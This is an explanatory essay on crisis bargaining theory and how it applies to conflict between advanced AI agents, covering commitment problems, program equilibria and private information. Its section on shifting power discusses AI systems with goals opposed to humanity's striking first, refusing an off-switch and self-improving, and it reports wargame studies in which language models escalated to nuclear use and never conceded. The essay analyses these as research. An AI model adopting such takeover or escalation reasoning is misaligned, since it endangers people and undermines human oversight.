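# Rational crisis bargaining and why rational AI agents might still go to war

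## Why war between rational agents is a puzzle

Crisis bargaining is negotiation in which either side can end the talks by fighting. Political scientists developed the theory to study disputes between states, and it now supplies the standard account of why wars happen. According to Lake and Wan's *Paradigm Shift* (2025), the field used to explain a war by what the winner hoped to gain, but since the mid-1990s it has come to explain war as a failure to strike a bargain. War destroys things that both sides value, so for any war there is some settlement that would have left both better off. Two rational opponents who know this should look for that settlement and agree on it, yet wars recur.

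The research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020) applies the puzzle to advanced AI. It first appeared in December 2019 as a series of posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to reduce risks of astronomical suffering, published it in January 2020. The Effective Altruism Foundation, the agenda's original home, explained in its plans for 2020 that it chose the subject because threats by powerful AI agents may be among the largest sources of future suffering, and because the Cold War showed how dangerous such threats can be even between humans.

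The agenda defines transformative AI as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A cooperation failure is an outcome in which actors equipped with such AI waste a great deal of value, possibly on a catastrophic scale, through destructive conflict, coercion, or individually rational choices that leave them all worse off. The actors can be autonomous machines or people with narrow but powerful AI tools. Clifton expects the losses to grow as the actors become more capable. Machines may differ from humans in how well they can commit to a promise, rewrite themselves or build successors, and predict one another, so results about human bargaining may not apply to them unchanged.

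Section 4 of the agenda looks for "peaceful bargaining strategies", a set of strategies, one for each player, that avoids destructive conflict and that rational agents prefer to a set that leads to it. Section 4.1 looks for them in the literature on crisis bargaining between rational agents. Clifton does not assume that AI systems will adopt such strategies by default. Human overseers may dictate how a system bargains, training may instil human-like rules of thumb, and even fully rational agents may aim at different peaceful outcomes.

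### The bargaining range

Most of this literature builds on the model in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995). The model is a game in the technical sense, which means it specifies the players, the actions available to each, and the payoff each player gets from each combination of actions. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player values the result.

Two states, A and B, dispute a stake worth 1, such as a stretch of territory. A peaceful settlement gives A a share x and B the remaining 1 − x. Either state can fight instead. War is a costly lottery in which A wins the whole stake with probability p, B wins it with probability 1 − p, and they bear costs c_A and c_B whoever wins. The expected value of war is therefore p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − c_A = p − c_A for A, and 1 − p − c_B for B.

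A prefers the settlement to war whenever x is greater than p − c_A. B prefers it whenever 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − c_B, or equivalently, when x is less than p + c_B. Both sides therefore prefer any share for A between p − c_A and p + c_B to war. This interval, called the bargaining range, has width c_A + c_B, the total cost of the war, so it exists as long as fighting costs anything.

Suppose A and B dispute a stake worth 1, A would win a war with probability 0.6, and war would cost each side 0.1. War is then worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, or 0.8 in total, so they could share the remaining 0.2 by not fighting. Any settlement that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 leaves neither side worse off than war would. At a share of 0.6, for instance, each side gains 0.1 over war. If A would win with probability 0.8, the range would move to between 0.7 and 0.9 and keep its width. Lake and Wan draw the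 general lesson that power decides who gets more in a settlement but does not by itself make war more likely.

Fearon gives an example with money. Two players can split $100, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so any split that gives each player more than $30 leaves both better off. In the model, c is each side's cost of fighting as a share of the prize. If the prize were $1,000 and fighting still cost $20, c would fall from 0.2 to 0.02 and the range of acceptable splits would shrink from 40 per cent of the prize to 4 per cent. The range would still be $40 wide, but a settlement would have to divide the prize more precisely to fall within it.

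Economists call an outcome inefficient if another outcome would have been better for everyone. War in the model is always inefficient ex post (once it is over), because both sides would have preferred the same final division without the costs. This is true even if both leaders wanted the war and thought it worth the gamble. Fearon shows that even in these cases, under broad conditions, a settlement existed that both sides would have accepted, and asks what kept them from agreeing on it beforehand. Historians and political scientists had often assumed that no such settlement existed, so they treated these wars as needing no further explanation.

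Two familiar explanations fail this test. Kenneth Waltz, an influential theorist of international relations, traced war to anarchy, the lack of any authority above states that could stop them from fighting. But anarchy only makes war possible. A and B are free to fight in the example, and both still do better with 0.6 and 0.4. The other explanation is that states fight when each expects the gains to exceed the costs. Both sides meet that condition in the example, since war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, which is better than getting nothing. But each side has to compare war with the best deal it could reach, rather than with getting nothing, and both can reach a deal that is better than war.

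The result assumes, among other things, that each state acts as a single agent that bears the costs of its wars. A ruler who enjoys the spoils while soldiers and taxpayers bear the losses may have no reason to settle. Fearon sets this problem aside, though he thinks it matters a great deal in practice. The same split between who gains and who loses could arise between an AI system and the people it acts for. Clifton adds that some AI systems may not resemble rational agents at all, for example if training has left them with a mix of heuristics that no utility function captures.

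The model also assumes that there is one true probability of victory. The parties may estimate it differently, and if both are optimistic they can fail to see any settlement that both prefer to war, but rational parties know that such settlements exist. The model further assumes that neither side likes risk. Dislike of risk makes settlement easier. If each side's payoff is the square root of its share, a common way to represent risk aversion, then both sides would prefer any split that gives A a share between 0.36 and 0.84 to war, even if war had no costs. A leader who likes risk is closer to a compulsive gambler, and Fearon doubts that many leaders have been like that, with Hitler as a possible exception.

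The last assumption is that the parties can divide the stake as finely as they like. A stake that can't be divided this way is one of the three explanations for war that Fearon considers logically sound. The other two are private information, which each side has an incentive to misrepresent, and commitment problems, in which one side would later gain by breaking the deal, for instance because its power is growing.

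### Stakes that cannot be divided

Suppose the stake in the example can't be divided, so A's share can only be 0 or 1. Neither is in the range from 0.5 to 0.7 that both sides would accept. A would rather fight for an expected 0.5 than concede and get nothing, and B would rather fight for an expected 0.3. They therefore go to war, although both are rational and neither hides anything. For either side to concede, its cost of war would have to be much higher, above 0.6 for A or above 0.4 for B.

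Fearon accepts the logic but doubts that it explains many wars. Most disputes between states involve several issues at once, so a state that gives way on one can ask for something on another. States can also pay for concessions, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. In 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Where an issue really has only two possible outcomes, the parties can take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families and so avoided internal wars.

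The hard cases are those in which such devices are available in theory but nobody uses them. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. Fearon notes that the rival candidates could in principle have alternated, with three years for one and a year for the other, but this would have broken so many conventions that it would have been unacceptable at home. He concludes that domestic politics, rather than anything in the issues themselves, makes such issues indivisible. Lake and Wan make a similar allowance for territory to which people have a religious or nationalist attachment. An AI agent that answers to no public might escape these constraints, but one that bargains for a government would still face them.

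Clifton pushes the lottery idea further with an example of "simulated conflict", adapted from the political scientist Robert Powell. Two countries dispute a territory that they cannot split. Each can surrender or fight, and with the numbers used so far the payoffs, A's first, are these:

| | B surrenders | B fights |
|---|---|---|
| **A surrenders** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **A fights** | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.3 |

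A does better by fighting whether B surrenders (1 against 0) or fights (0.5 against 0), and the same goes for B. Both fighting is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only choice of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone.

Suppose both countries trust a war simulator in which A wins 60 per cent of the runs. They agree to run it once and give the whole territory to the simulated winner. A's expected payoff is 0.6 and B's is 0.4. Each has the same chance of getting the territory as in a real war, and each avoids the 0.1 it would lose by fighting. If both will accept the result, indivisibility is no longer a reason to fight. This approach would suit AI systems well if they could build simulators that their opponents trusted. If both sides agree on the probability, a weighted coin would work equally well.

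The weak point is the promise to accept the result. In the agenda's version of the game, simulated fighting replaces real fighting, so a country that loses the draw cannot start a war afterwards. If it could, the scheme would fail. The loser would get nothing from the draw, while war would still be worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. Whichever country lost would therefore attack, and both can foresee this before the draw. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) makes the same point with two countries that draw lots for a holy site, where the loser has no reason to concede without some prior commitment.

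If the stake can be divided, the deal holds without any outside guarantee as long as the balance of power stays the same. A has no wish to fight for 0.5 when it already holds 0.6, and B has no wish to fight for 0.3 when it holds 0.4. A lottery over an indivisible stake is fair before the draw, but it leaves the loser with nothing and therefore with a reason to fight. Indivisibility thus turns into a commitment problem. Clifton and colleagues support the same conclusion with a theorem that Kalai and others published in 2010. When no one has private information, agents who can make conditional commitments and randomise jointly have an equilibrium for any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone. An indivisible prize is therefore an obstacle to peace only if the agents cannot draw lots or cannot bind themselves to the result.

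### When war costs an agent little or nothing

The argument so far assumes that war is costly to the agents themselves. If no outcome exists that they all prefer to fighting, then war is efficient by their standards and there is no bargaining failure to explain. Clifton and colleagues describe two kinds of agent for which this could be true. A purely spiteful agent acts as though its goal were to minimise the other's payoff. An unforgiving agent would rather punish its opponent indefinitely than accept any settlement other than the one it prefers. Two unforgiving agents that prefer different settlements would behave like agents that had committed themselves to incompatible demands, although neither chose to make such a commitment.

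They regard such cases as "prima facie quite unlikely" because the preferences involved are extreme. An agent would have to care so much about harming its opponent, or about getting its own way, that nothing the other side could offer would make up for giving that up. They worry more about moderate versions of these preferences, which they call conflict-prone preferences. Agents with these preferences still lose by fighting, but they lose less by their own standards, so they prefer a narrower range of deals to war.

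In the example, the range of settlements that both sides would accept shrinks quickly. Suppose that each side subtracts half of the other's payoff from its own. B's losses in a war now partly offset A's own, so the smallest share that A will accept rises from 0.5 to about 0.57. B's demands rise in the same way, so the largest share it will leave to A falls from 0.7 to about 0.63. This moderate spite removes two thirds of the range. If each side minded the other's gains as much as it valued its own, the range would close completely. A taste for risk can also close the range, even without spite. If each side's payoff from a settlement is the square of its share, A will hold out for about 0.71 and B for about 0.55, which add up to more than the total available.

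Mildly conflict-prone preferences narrow the range of deals that both sides prefer to war but do not eliminate it, so agents with these preferences would not fight if they could commit themselves, hid nothing and aimed at the same deal. But when the range is narrow, a small misjudgement of the other side's strength, or a small difference over what counts as a fair split, is enough to put an offer outside it.

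AI systems could acquire such preferences in training. Evolutionary game theorists have studied how selection can favour spite and aggression towards outsiders, and Clifton and colleagues suggest that some training set-ups would exert similar pressure. If developers keep the agents that score best relative to their opponents, an agent can gain by giving up some of its own score to lower a rival's by more. This argument is an analogy with evolution, so it doesn't show how often training would produce spite. As a precaution, developers could look for environments that reward relative performance and remove them where this does not make the agents less competitive. An AI that learned to bargain from human behaviour could also pick up human biases, and so reject offers that the same people, on reflection, would have wanted it to accept.

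## Commitment problems: when a peaceful deal cannot be made binding

The loser of a lottery over an indivisible stake has a reason to break its word once it sees the result. A side can also have a reason to break a deal over a stake that divides easily, if the balance of power is changing or if one side would gain by attacking first. Fearon identifies three forms of commitment problem: preventive war, pre-emptive war, and war over territory that makes its holder stronger. All three can occur even when neither side hides anything and both agree on the odds of winning.

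### Preventive war

In a preventive war, a declining power attacks a rising one while it still has the advantage. The usual explanation is that the declining power expects to be attacked later. Fearon objects that this explanation ignores bargaining. The rising power does not want a war while it is weak, so it should be willing to make concessions now and promise more for the future. An explanation of preventive war has to show why that offer fails.

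This two-period example uses numbers invented for illustration. A and B dispute a prize worth 1 today and another worth 1 tomorrow. A war today settles who gets both prizes, and a war at either time costs each side 0.1. A would win with probability 0.8 today but only 0.2 tomorrow. War today is therefore worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5 to A and 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. Together they would get 1.8 from war, while peace would leave them the full 2 to share.

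Even if B offers A all of today's prize, A needs at least 0.5 of tomorrow's to do as well as it would by fighting. By tomorrow B will be strong, and war will be worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 to it, so B will not need to leave A more than 0.3. B can promise today to give A 0.6 of tomorrow's prize, but A knows that B will have no reason to keep the promise.

| | A gets | B gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| War today | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
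| The most A can get if B's promise does not bind | 1.3 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| A binding deal: A takes today's prize and 0.6 of tomorrow's | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.0 |

So A attacks, and both end up 0.1 worse off than under the binding deal. B would have gained by binding itself to that deal. A does not need to fear an attack tomorrow, because the peace it would have to accept then is bad enough to make it attack now. Fearon therefore traces preventive war to the inability to commit, not to the growth of one side's power in itself.

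Whether A attacks depends on the size of the shift. By waiting, A loses 0.6 of tomorrow's prize, because its chance of winning falls by that much. B can compensate A with the 0.2 of today's prize that A could not expect to win by fighting, plus the 0.2 that the two sides save by avoiding war. This total of 0.4 is too little. If A's chance of winning fell only from 0.8 to 0.4, the compensation would just cover the loss, and A would have no reason to attack.

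Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) argues that bargaining breaks down when power shifts so far and so fast that the rising side cannot compensate the declining side before the shift takes effect. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), cites later work by Fearon finding that rational parties may still be able to bargain through a continuous shift. Sudden shifts are more dangerous. Goldstein's examples include Russia's completion of the Trans-Siberian railway in 1904 and the Iraqi nuclear programme, which led Israel to bomb a reactor in 1981.

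### First strikes and strategic territory

A pre-emptive war can break out even when the long-run balance of power is stable, if attacking first brings a large enough advantage. Suppose A and B dispute a single prize worth 1, and war again costs each side 0.1. A wins with probability 0.75 if it strikes first but only 0.45 if B does. A surprise attack is therefore worth 0.65 to A, so A will hold back only if it gets at least that much. A surprise attack is worth 0.45 to B, so B will hold back only if A gets no more than 0.55. No division satisfies both, because the first-strike advantage of 0.3 exceeds the total cost of war, 0.2.

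If both sides rush to attack at the same moment, each does worse than it would have under a split that matched its chance of winning. They could have had that split if each could have made a binding promise not to strike first.

In Fearon's remaining case, the thing in dispute is itself a source of power. Suppose A holds half of a territory worth 1 and would win a war for all of it with probability 0.7. Each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, so A will settle for nothing less than 0.6. B could give A the extra tenth. But if that tenth is high ground that raises A's chance of winning to 0.9, A will next demand at least 0.8, and each further concession will make it stronger. B may do better to fight now, while war is still worth 0.2 to it. Goldstein, following Fearon, suggests that the Golan Heights posed this problem in the 1967 Six-Day War, since whoever held them would have a decisive military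 advantage.

Disarmament raises the same problem. As the essay *freeing thucydides* points out, neighbours can promise not to exploit a country that gives up its weapons, but they can break that promise at will once it has disarmed.

### How AI systems could bind themselves

States have no court that can hold them to a treaty. AI systems might not need one, because other systems could inspect their code. Game theorists study this idea with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the version in Clifton's research agenda, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. Defecting is better whatever the other player does, so both defect, although both would prefer mutual cooperation.

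In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz modified the game so that each player submits a program, and each program can read the other's source code before it acts. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) restates his solution. Both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the opponent's program is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise. The two programs therefore cooperate, and each player earns −1. If one player submits a different program, the opponent's program defects, and that player gets −2 at best. Neither player gains by switching, so cooperation is an equilibrium even in a game played only once.

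The rule is brittle because two programs that behave identically but differ in a single line of code will defect against each other. Oesterheld instead proposes a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates how its opponent would play against it and copies that move. The chance of cooperating outright keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), analysing code proved so unreliable in a 2013 tournament of programs that could read each other's code that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. Language models seem to do better. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), a population of models that wrote programs and read each other's code reached approximate program equilibria, although some had started with deceptive or purely self-interested objectives.

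In the two-period example, B could show A a program that hands over 0.6 of tomorrow's prize if A does not attack today. This would satisfy A only if B could not rewrite the program overnight. Reading an agent's code shows what it will do only as long as the code stays the same, so an agent that can modify itself can also undo its promises.

Clifton and colleagues describe a way around this, sometimes called a value handshake. The two agents jointly build a successor that acts in their place and whose goal is to carry out the treaty. Once the successor controls what B used to control, B can no longer take back the 0.6. Before that, both sides have to verify that the successor will do what the treaty requires, and both have to give up enough power that neither can overrule it. If one side disarmed sooner, the other could be tempted to strike first during the handover.

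### Why early systems may lack these abilities

These solutions require mature technology, and Clifton and colleagues expect the most dangerous period to come before that technology exists. The first powerful systems may be opaque to one another. They might be able to design more transparent successors, but if that takes time and effort, a system that does this could fall behind a rival that spends the same resources on getting stronger. Each would then put off becoming transparent, even if both would be safer doing it together.

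AI systems might be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can build trustworthy successors or examine an opponent's inner workings. During that period, they would be little better than humans at making deals binding, and their power could shift much faster than states' power usually does.

Military AI already raises a version of the commitment problem. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) considers two countries that sign an arms control agreement while each relies on its own AI model to help make decisions. No existing method can verify that an advanced model will not make choices that lead to catastrophic escalation, so neither country can be sure that the other will keep the agreement.

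Partial progress could make things worse. Clifton and colleagues warn that more credible commitments may encourage actors to make more threats, and so to carry out more of them. Suppose a threatener gains 0.3 if the target gives in and loses 0.2 if it has to carry out the threat. The threat is worth making only if the target is more than 40 per cent likely to give in. If commitments are so weak that only 30 per cent of targets would give in, nobody makes such threats. If better technology raises the figure to 50 per cent, threats become profitable and half of them end in destruction. The damage falls again only when nearly every target gives in, and by then extortion almost always works.

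Human legal systems avoid part of this danger by enforcing only some commitments. They enforce contracts, which has allowed a great deal of trade, but as Clifton notes, the law typically does not let people who make threats arrange to be jailed if they don't carry them out. If a technology let AI agents bind themselves to anything, they could use it to commit to threats as easily as to treaties.

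### Shifting power between AIs and humans

Goldstein argues that a conflict between humanity and AI would be especially prone to preventive war. He considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with humanity's, can reason strategically, and have roughly human-level power. Much weaker systems would pose little threat, and much stronger ones would have no need to bargain. Facing systems of roughly equal power, humanity is in the position of A in the two-period example. It may have the advantage now but expects to lose it, and the AIs cannot credibly promise to honour today's terms once they are stronger. Humans would then have a reason to attack early, and the AIs, anticipating this, would have a reason to strike first.

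He gives three reasons to expect a large and fast shift. Models improve predictably as developers train them with more data and computing power. Some abilities appear suddenly. AI systems also increasingly help to improve AI systems, which could speed up further advances. Some of the likely disputes would also resemble the one over high ground. AIs would become stronger if humans allowed them to improve themselves, and weaker if they accepted an off-switch. Either concession would change each side's chances of winning the next dispute, and a partial concession would change them by less.

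The argument explains how a shift in power could lead to war better than it shows how likely war is. War follows only if the shift is too large for the rising side to compensate the other side, and nobody knows how gains in AI capability translate into chances of victory. In his discussion of information, Goldstein himself notes that there is no obvious way to turn a benchmark score into the odds of winning a war. He also reports a finding from research on rising powers that suggests war is less likely when a power is content with existing arrangements, for instance because it profits from trade, since it then has less reason to renegotiate them.

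One of his proposals is to cap the growth of AI capabilities, and in particular to limit the use of AI to improve AI, so that any shift in power stays small. But humans would first have to solve a commitment problem among themselves, since a company or state that secretly broke the cap could gain on its rivals. Another proposal is to give AI systems property and contract rights so that both sides have more to lose from war. The two-period example shows why this could help. If the loss of trade raised the cost of war from 0.1 to 0.2 for each side, war today would be worth 1.4 to A. A could also get 1.4 peacefully, because B would concede up to 0.4 tomorrow. A would no longer gain by attacking, even though its power would still be falling just as fast.

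Goldstein counts a lack of shared limits on war as a further commitment problem. Human enemies have often spared cities or refrained from using gas because each side could see an obvious line and expected the other to respect it. An AI with no cities, civilians or territory might offer no such line. In his example, a limited war is worth 0.4 to each side and total war 0.1, while a side that wages total war against a restrained opponent gets 0.3. A side that expects restraint therefore does best to show it, so neither side has a reason to break an agreement to limit the war. The difficulty is getting both sides to expect restraint, which is more a problem of equilibrium selection than of commitment.

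### Language models in simulated crises

Several experiments have put language models in charge of rival powers. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of nuclear-armed states in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

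At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. Full strategic war occurred three times, twice because the simulation randomly escalated a less extreme choice. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear moves.

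Some of the games had one rising and one declining power, and in all of these Payne found models reasoning that they should act before the balance shifted. Claude, playing the rising power, wrote that it had to press its advantage because the chance might not come again. But this was almost the wording of the scenario it was given, so it is weak evidence that models arrive at preventive reasoning unprompted. Players also had no way to sign an enforceable deal, and each game ended with a winner and a loser. The models tended to escalate under these conditions, but the games did not test whether binding agreements would have stopped them.

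*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* describes two earlier studies that also found escalation. In a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, all five models tested escalated to some degree, and a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues had similar results for 12 newer models. However, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) cites work by Lamparth and colleagues in which changes to the scenario significantly altered the models' responses, and notes that Payne ran all his simulations in English.

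*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) reports a simpler experiment that comes closer to the theory. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini were used in 320 games, 80 under each of four conditions. In each game, models repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing, and any attack ended the game. The payoffs were ranked as in a Prisoner's Dilemma: attacking alone was best, then mutual restraint, then mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing was worst.

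| Condition | Games ending in war |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
| The same, with public messages | 42.5% |
| Three agents | 81.3% |
| Two agents, told there are exactly 10 rounds | 100% |

The last result is a textbook commitment failure. In round 10 neither agent has future peace to protect, so neither can credibly promise not to attack. Both can expect an attack in round 10, which removes the reason for restraint in round 9, and so on back to the first round. Several models wrote out this reasoning, and 60 of the 80 games ended in the first round.

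The messages were not binding, but they reduced the number of wars by about a third. In one game GPT-5 tried to create a commitment device by proposing that each side announce any attack one round in advance, but nothing enforced the rule. In 27 of the 34 wars that still occurred with messages, one side attacked while the other was holding back. Across all conditions, GPT-5 ended up at war in 96.3 per cent of its games and Sonnet in 32.5 per cent, so the overall rates depend heavily on which models Chupilkin chose.

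Researchers have begun to test binding agreements directly, though in less warlike settings. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), models negotiate before a trading game, another model writes the agreed terms into a structured contract, and the software enforces it at the end. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* describes a 2026 benchmark that compares contracts with repeated play, reputation and outside mediators. In that benchmark, stronger reasoners defected more readily in games played only once, so better reasoning does not make up for a missing commitment device. An experiment on preventive war would have to let the balance of power shift on a known schedule and compare games in which the models can sign an enforceable treaty with games in which they can only talk. Chupilkin lists shifting power as a possible extension of his design.

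## Private information: when no procedure can guarantee peace

Even when any deal they sign will hold, two sides can still go to war if each knows something about its own strength or costs that the other does not. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two countries disagree about their relative strength. In Fearon's example, two players either divide $100 or pay $20 each to fight for it. If both are certain of winning, each will demand at least $80, so no split can satisfy both.

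Fearon objects that rational players should not stay in this position. He relies on the economist John Harsanyi's argument that two rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate. So if they disagree about the odds, at least one must know something the other doesn't. Each should then distrust its own estimate, and both would gain by pooling what they know, because that would show them a settlement they both prefer to war. In 1914, for instance, German leaders could have asked Britain and Russia what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia. An explanation of war has to show why German leaders could not have relied on the answers.

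### Why talk is not enough

Both sides want to avoid war, but each also wants good terms. A state can win concessions by seeming stronger or more willing to fight than it is. Sometimes it instead has reason to hide its strength, because an opponent that knew of a new weapon could prepare for it. So its opponent has little reason to believe what it says about its strength or its willingness to fight.

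Suppose again that A would win a war with probability 0.6 and that war would cost it 0.1. This time war would cost B either 0.1 or 0.3, and only B knows which. A makes one demand, and B either accepts it or goes to war. B will accept a demand of up to 0.7 if war would cost it 0.1, and up to 0.9 if war would cost it 0.3.

If A demands 0.7, it gets 0.7 for certain. If it demands 0.9, a high-cost B concedes, but a low-cost B fights, and war is worth 0.5 to A. The larger demand is better for A whenever it thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to have high costs. If A puts that likelihood at 70 per cent, the larger demand is worth 0.78 on average, so A rationally accepts a 30 per cent chance of war.

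A gains nothing by asking B about its costs, because B would say they are low whether or not they are. A high-cost B would get 0.3 instead of 0.1 if A believed its costs were low. Fearon shows that, quite generally, A's best demand carries some risk of war if A cannot learn what B knows and A's own costs are not too high.

### A threshold for peace

This example allows only one demand and one reply. A mediator, an exchange of messages or several rounds of offers might make war less likely. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) ask whether any procedure could rule out war. They assume that agreements are voluntary, so either side can reject a settlement, even at the last moment, if it expects to do better by fighting.

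The argument uses a standard result in economics, the revelation principle, to cover every possible procedure at once. Suppose each side has a delegate negotiate for it. The side tells its delegate whether it is strong or weak, and the delegate plays the strategy that a side of that type would play in equilibrium. Lying would only make the delegate play the other type's strategy, and if that strategy were better for the side, the side would already have been playing it. So for any equilibrium of any procedure, there is a simpler procedure with the same outcome in which both sides just report their types and neither gains by lying. To show that no procedure can guarantee peace, it is therefore enough to show that no truthful procedure of this kind can.

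Suppose a procedure always ends in peace. A's strength affects what it would get from a war, but not how much it values a given share of the stake. If a strong A could expect a larger share than a weak A, a weak A would claim to be strong and collect it without risking war. Every type of A must therefore expect the same share, and that share has to be large enough to keep the strongest type from fighting. The same is true of B.

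Let P_A be A's average chance of winning when A is as strong as it can be, and let P_B be A's average chance of winning when B is as strong as it can be. A then needs at least P_A − c_A, and B needs at least 1 − P_B − c_B. The two shares add up to 1, so both demands can be met only if

c_A + c_B ≥ P_A − P_B.

Fey and Ramsay prove that when both sides know the costs but not each other's strength, some procedure guarantees peace if and only if this condition holds.

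As an illustration, suppose each side is strong or weak with equal chance, independently of the other. A's chance of winning is as follows:

| | B is strong | B is weak |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strong** | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| **A is weak** | 0.2 | 0.5 |

On average, a strong A wins 65 per cent of the time, and A wins 35 per cent of the time against a strong B. The threshold for the two sides' combined cost of war is therefore 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3. If war costs each side 0.1, a strong A will not settle for less than 0.55, and neither will a strong B. Their demands add up to 1.1, which is more than the whole prize, so no procedure can guarantee peace. If war costs each side 0.15, both strong types will accept 0.5, and a fixed even split keeps the peace.

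Even at costs of 0.1, every pairing has a bargaining range. A's share could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 if the sides are equally strong, or from 0.7 to 0.9 if only A is strong. But neither side knows which pairing they are in. In one possible procedure, both sides announce whether they are strong or weak. If only one claims to be strong, it gets 0.7 and the other gets 0.3. If both claim to be weak, they split the stake evenly, and if both claim to be strong, they fight.

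Under these rules a weak side that tells the truth gets either 0.3 or 0.5, which averages 0.4. If it claims to be strong, it gets 0.7 from a weak opponent but only 0.1 from a war with a strong one, which also averages 0.4. The risk of war therefore leaves it no reason to lie, but one case in four ends in war. Fey and Ramsay find more generally that stronger types can expect to do better than weaker ones only if there is some chance of war.

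The ability to sign binding agreements doesn't solve this problem by itself. A strong side that already knows its strength will not commit to any peaceful procedure from which it expects less than 0.55. If the two sides could sign before learning their own strength, each would expect only 0.4 from war and would commit to an even split.

A third party can also close the gap with money. In the example, adding 0.1 to the stake would give each side the 0.55 that its strongest type requires. The lower the cost of war, the larger this subsidy has to be, and Fey and Ramsay note that it can approach the value of the whole prize.

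Costs above the threshold make peace possible, but some procedures can still lead to war. Suppose only B knows the odds, and A thinks its chance of winning is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.8. The threshold is then 0.2. But if A makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand, the total cost of war must be at least 0.4 for A to choose a demand that every type of B accepts.

### Uncertainty about costs alone

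Peace can be guaranteed when both sides know the odds of winning and are unsure only about each other's costs. If A would win with probability 0.6, a fixed split of 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B always keeps the peace. Neither side can expect more than its share from war, whatever its costs, so neither needs to know the other's costs.

War was possible in the first example because A could choose its own demand. A would not voluntarily give up that right, because it expects 0.78 from its gamble and would get only 0.6 from the fixed split. Fey and Ramsay show that a peaceful procedure exists, but not that a side with the upper hand would agree to use it.

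They give a historical case of each kind of uncertainty. In the 1930s the British Foreign Office was fairly well informed about German armaments but did not know how far Hitler would go. Before the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would fight but did not know how well its army would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts.

Clifton raises two worries about applying these results to advanced AI. One is that the parties' costs are also likely to be private, and that expecting a shared prior about costs may be especially unrealistic. This worry matters little if only the costs are private, because a split that matches the known odds of winning avoids war whatever anyone believes about costs.

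If strength is private too, hidden costs do make peace harder. By Fey and Ramsay's reasoning, the common settlement must then satisfy a strong type with the lowest possible costs. Suppose each side's cost is either 0.1 or 0.2 with equal chance. A known cost of 0.15, the average, would be enough to guarantee peace. But a strong side with a cost of 0.1 still demands 0.55, so no procedure can guarantee it. Even here, the parties only have to agree on the lowest possible costs, which is easier than agreeing on a full probability distribution.

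### When the parties disagree about the odds

Clifton's other, more serious worry is about Fey and Ramsay's assumption that both sides share a prior over types and agree on each side's chance of winning for every pair of types. Near the threshold, a small disagreement can make a peaceful split fail. At costs of 0.15 each, the even split only just satisfies a strong A. If A estimates from its own model that its average chance of winning is 0.70 instead of 0.65, it will demand 0.55 and reject the even split.

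Disclosure would not resolve such a dispute if both sides knew the same facts but drew different conclusions from them. Harsanyi argued that ideally rational agents with the same information would reach the same conclusions. Fearon accepts, though, that real military analysts may disagree because war is complex, and he classes this as a limit on rationality. AI systems that estimate their models in different ways could disagree for the same reason. They could try to negotiate over which model to use, but each would prefer the model that favoured it, so they would first have to solve a new bargaining problem.

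Clifton suggests that the parties might let a trusted third party estimate the odds from public data, but he does not say what would make both sides trust its judgement. Such an estimate would be most useful where only costs are private, because the fixed split requires only an agreed figure for the odds. Where strength is private, a mediator that hears only what each side chooses to tell it is another procedure, so Fey and Ramsay's theorem applies to it too. To guarantee peace below the threshold, the mediator would have to inspect each side's strength itself or pay a subsidy.

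*Collaborative game specification* (Clifton 2021) proposes a way for agents to arrive at a common model without a third party. Each agent reports its own model of the situation. The agents then combine these models into one and use it to choose an outcome.

Clifton's illustration is a noisy version of Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to give way and both do worst if neither does. Each agent sees the payoffs with a random error and, by default, plays its part in whichever equilibrium looks best for the two of them together. A quarter of the time, each agent's estimate implies that the other should give way, so neither does. Under his procedure, they average their reported payoffs and both play the equilibrium that is best according to those averages.

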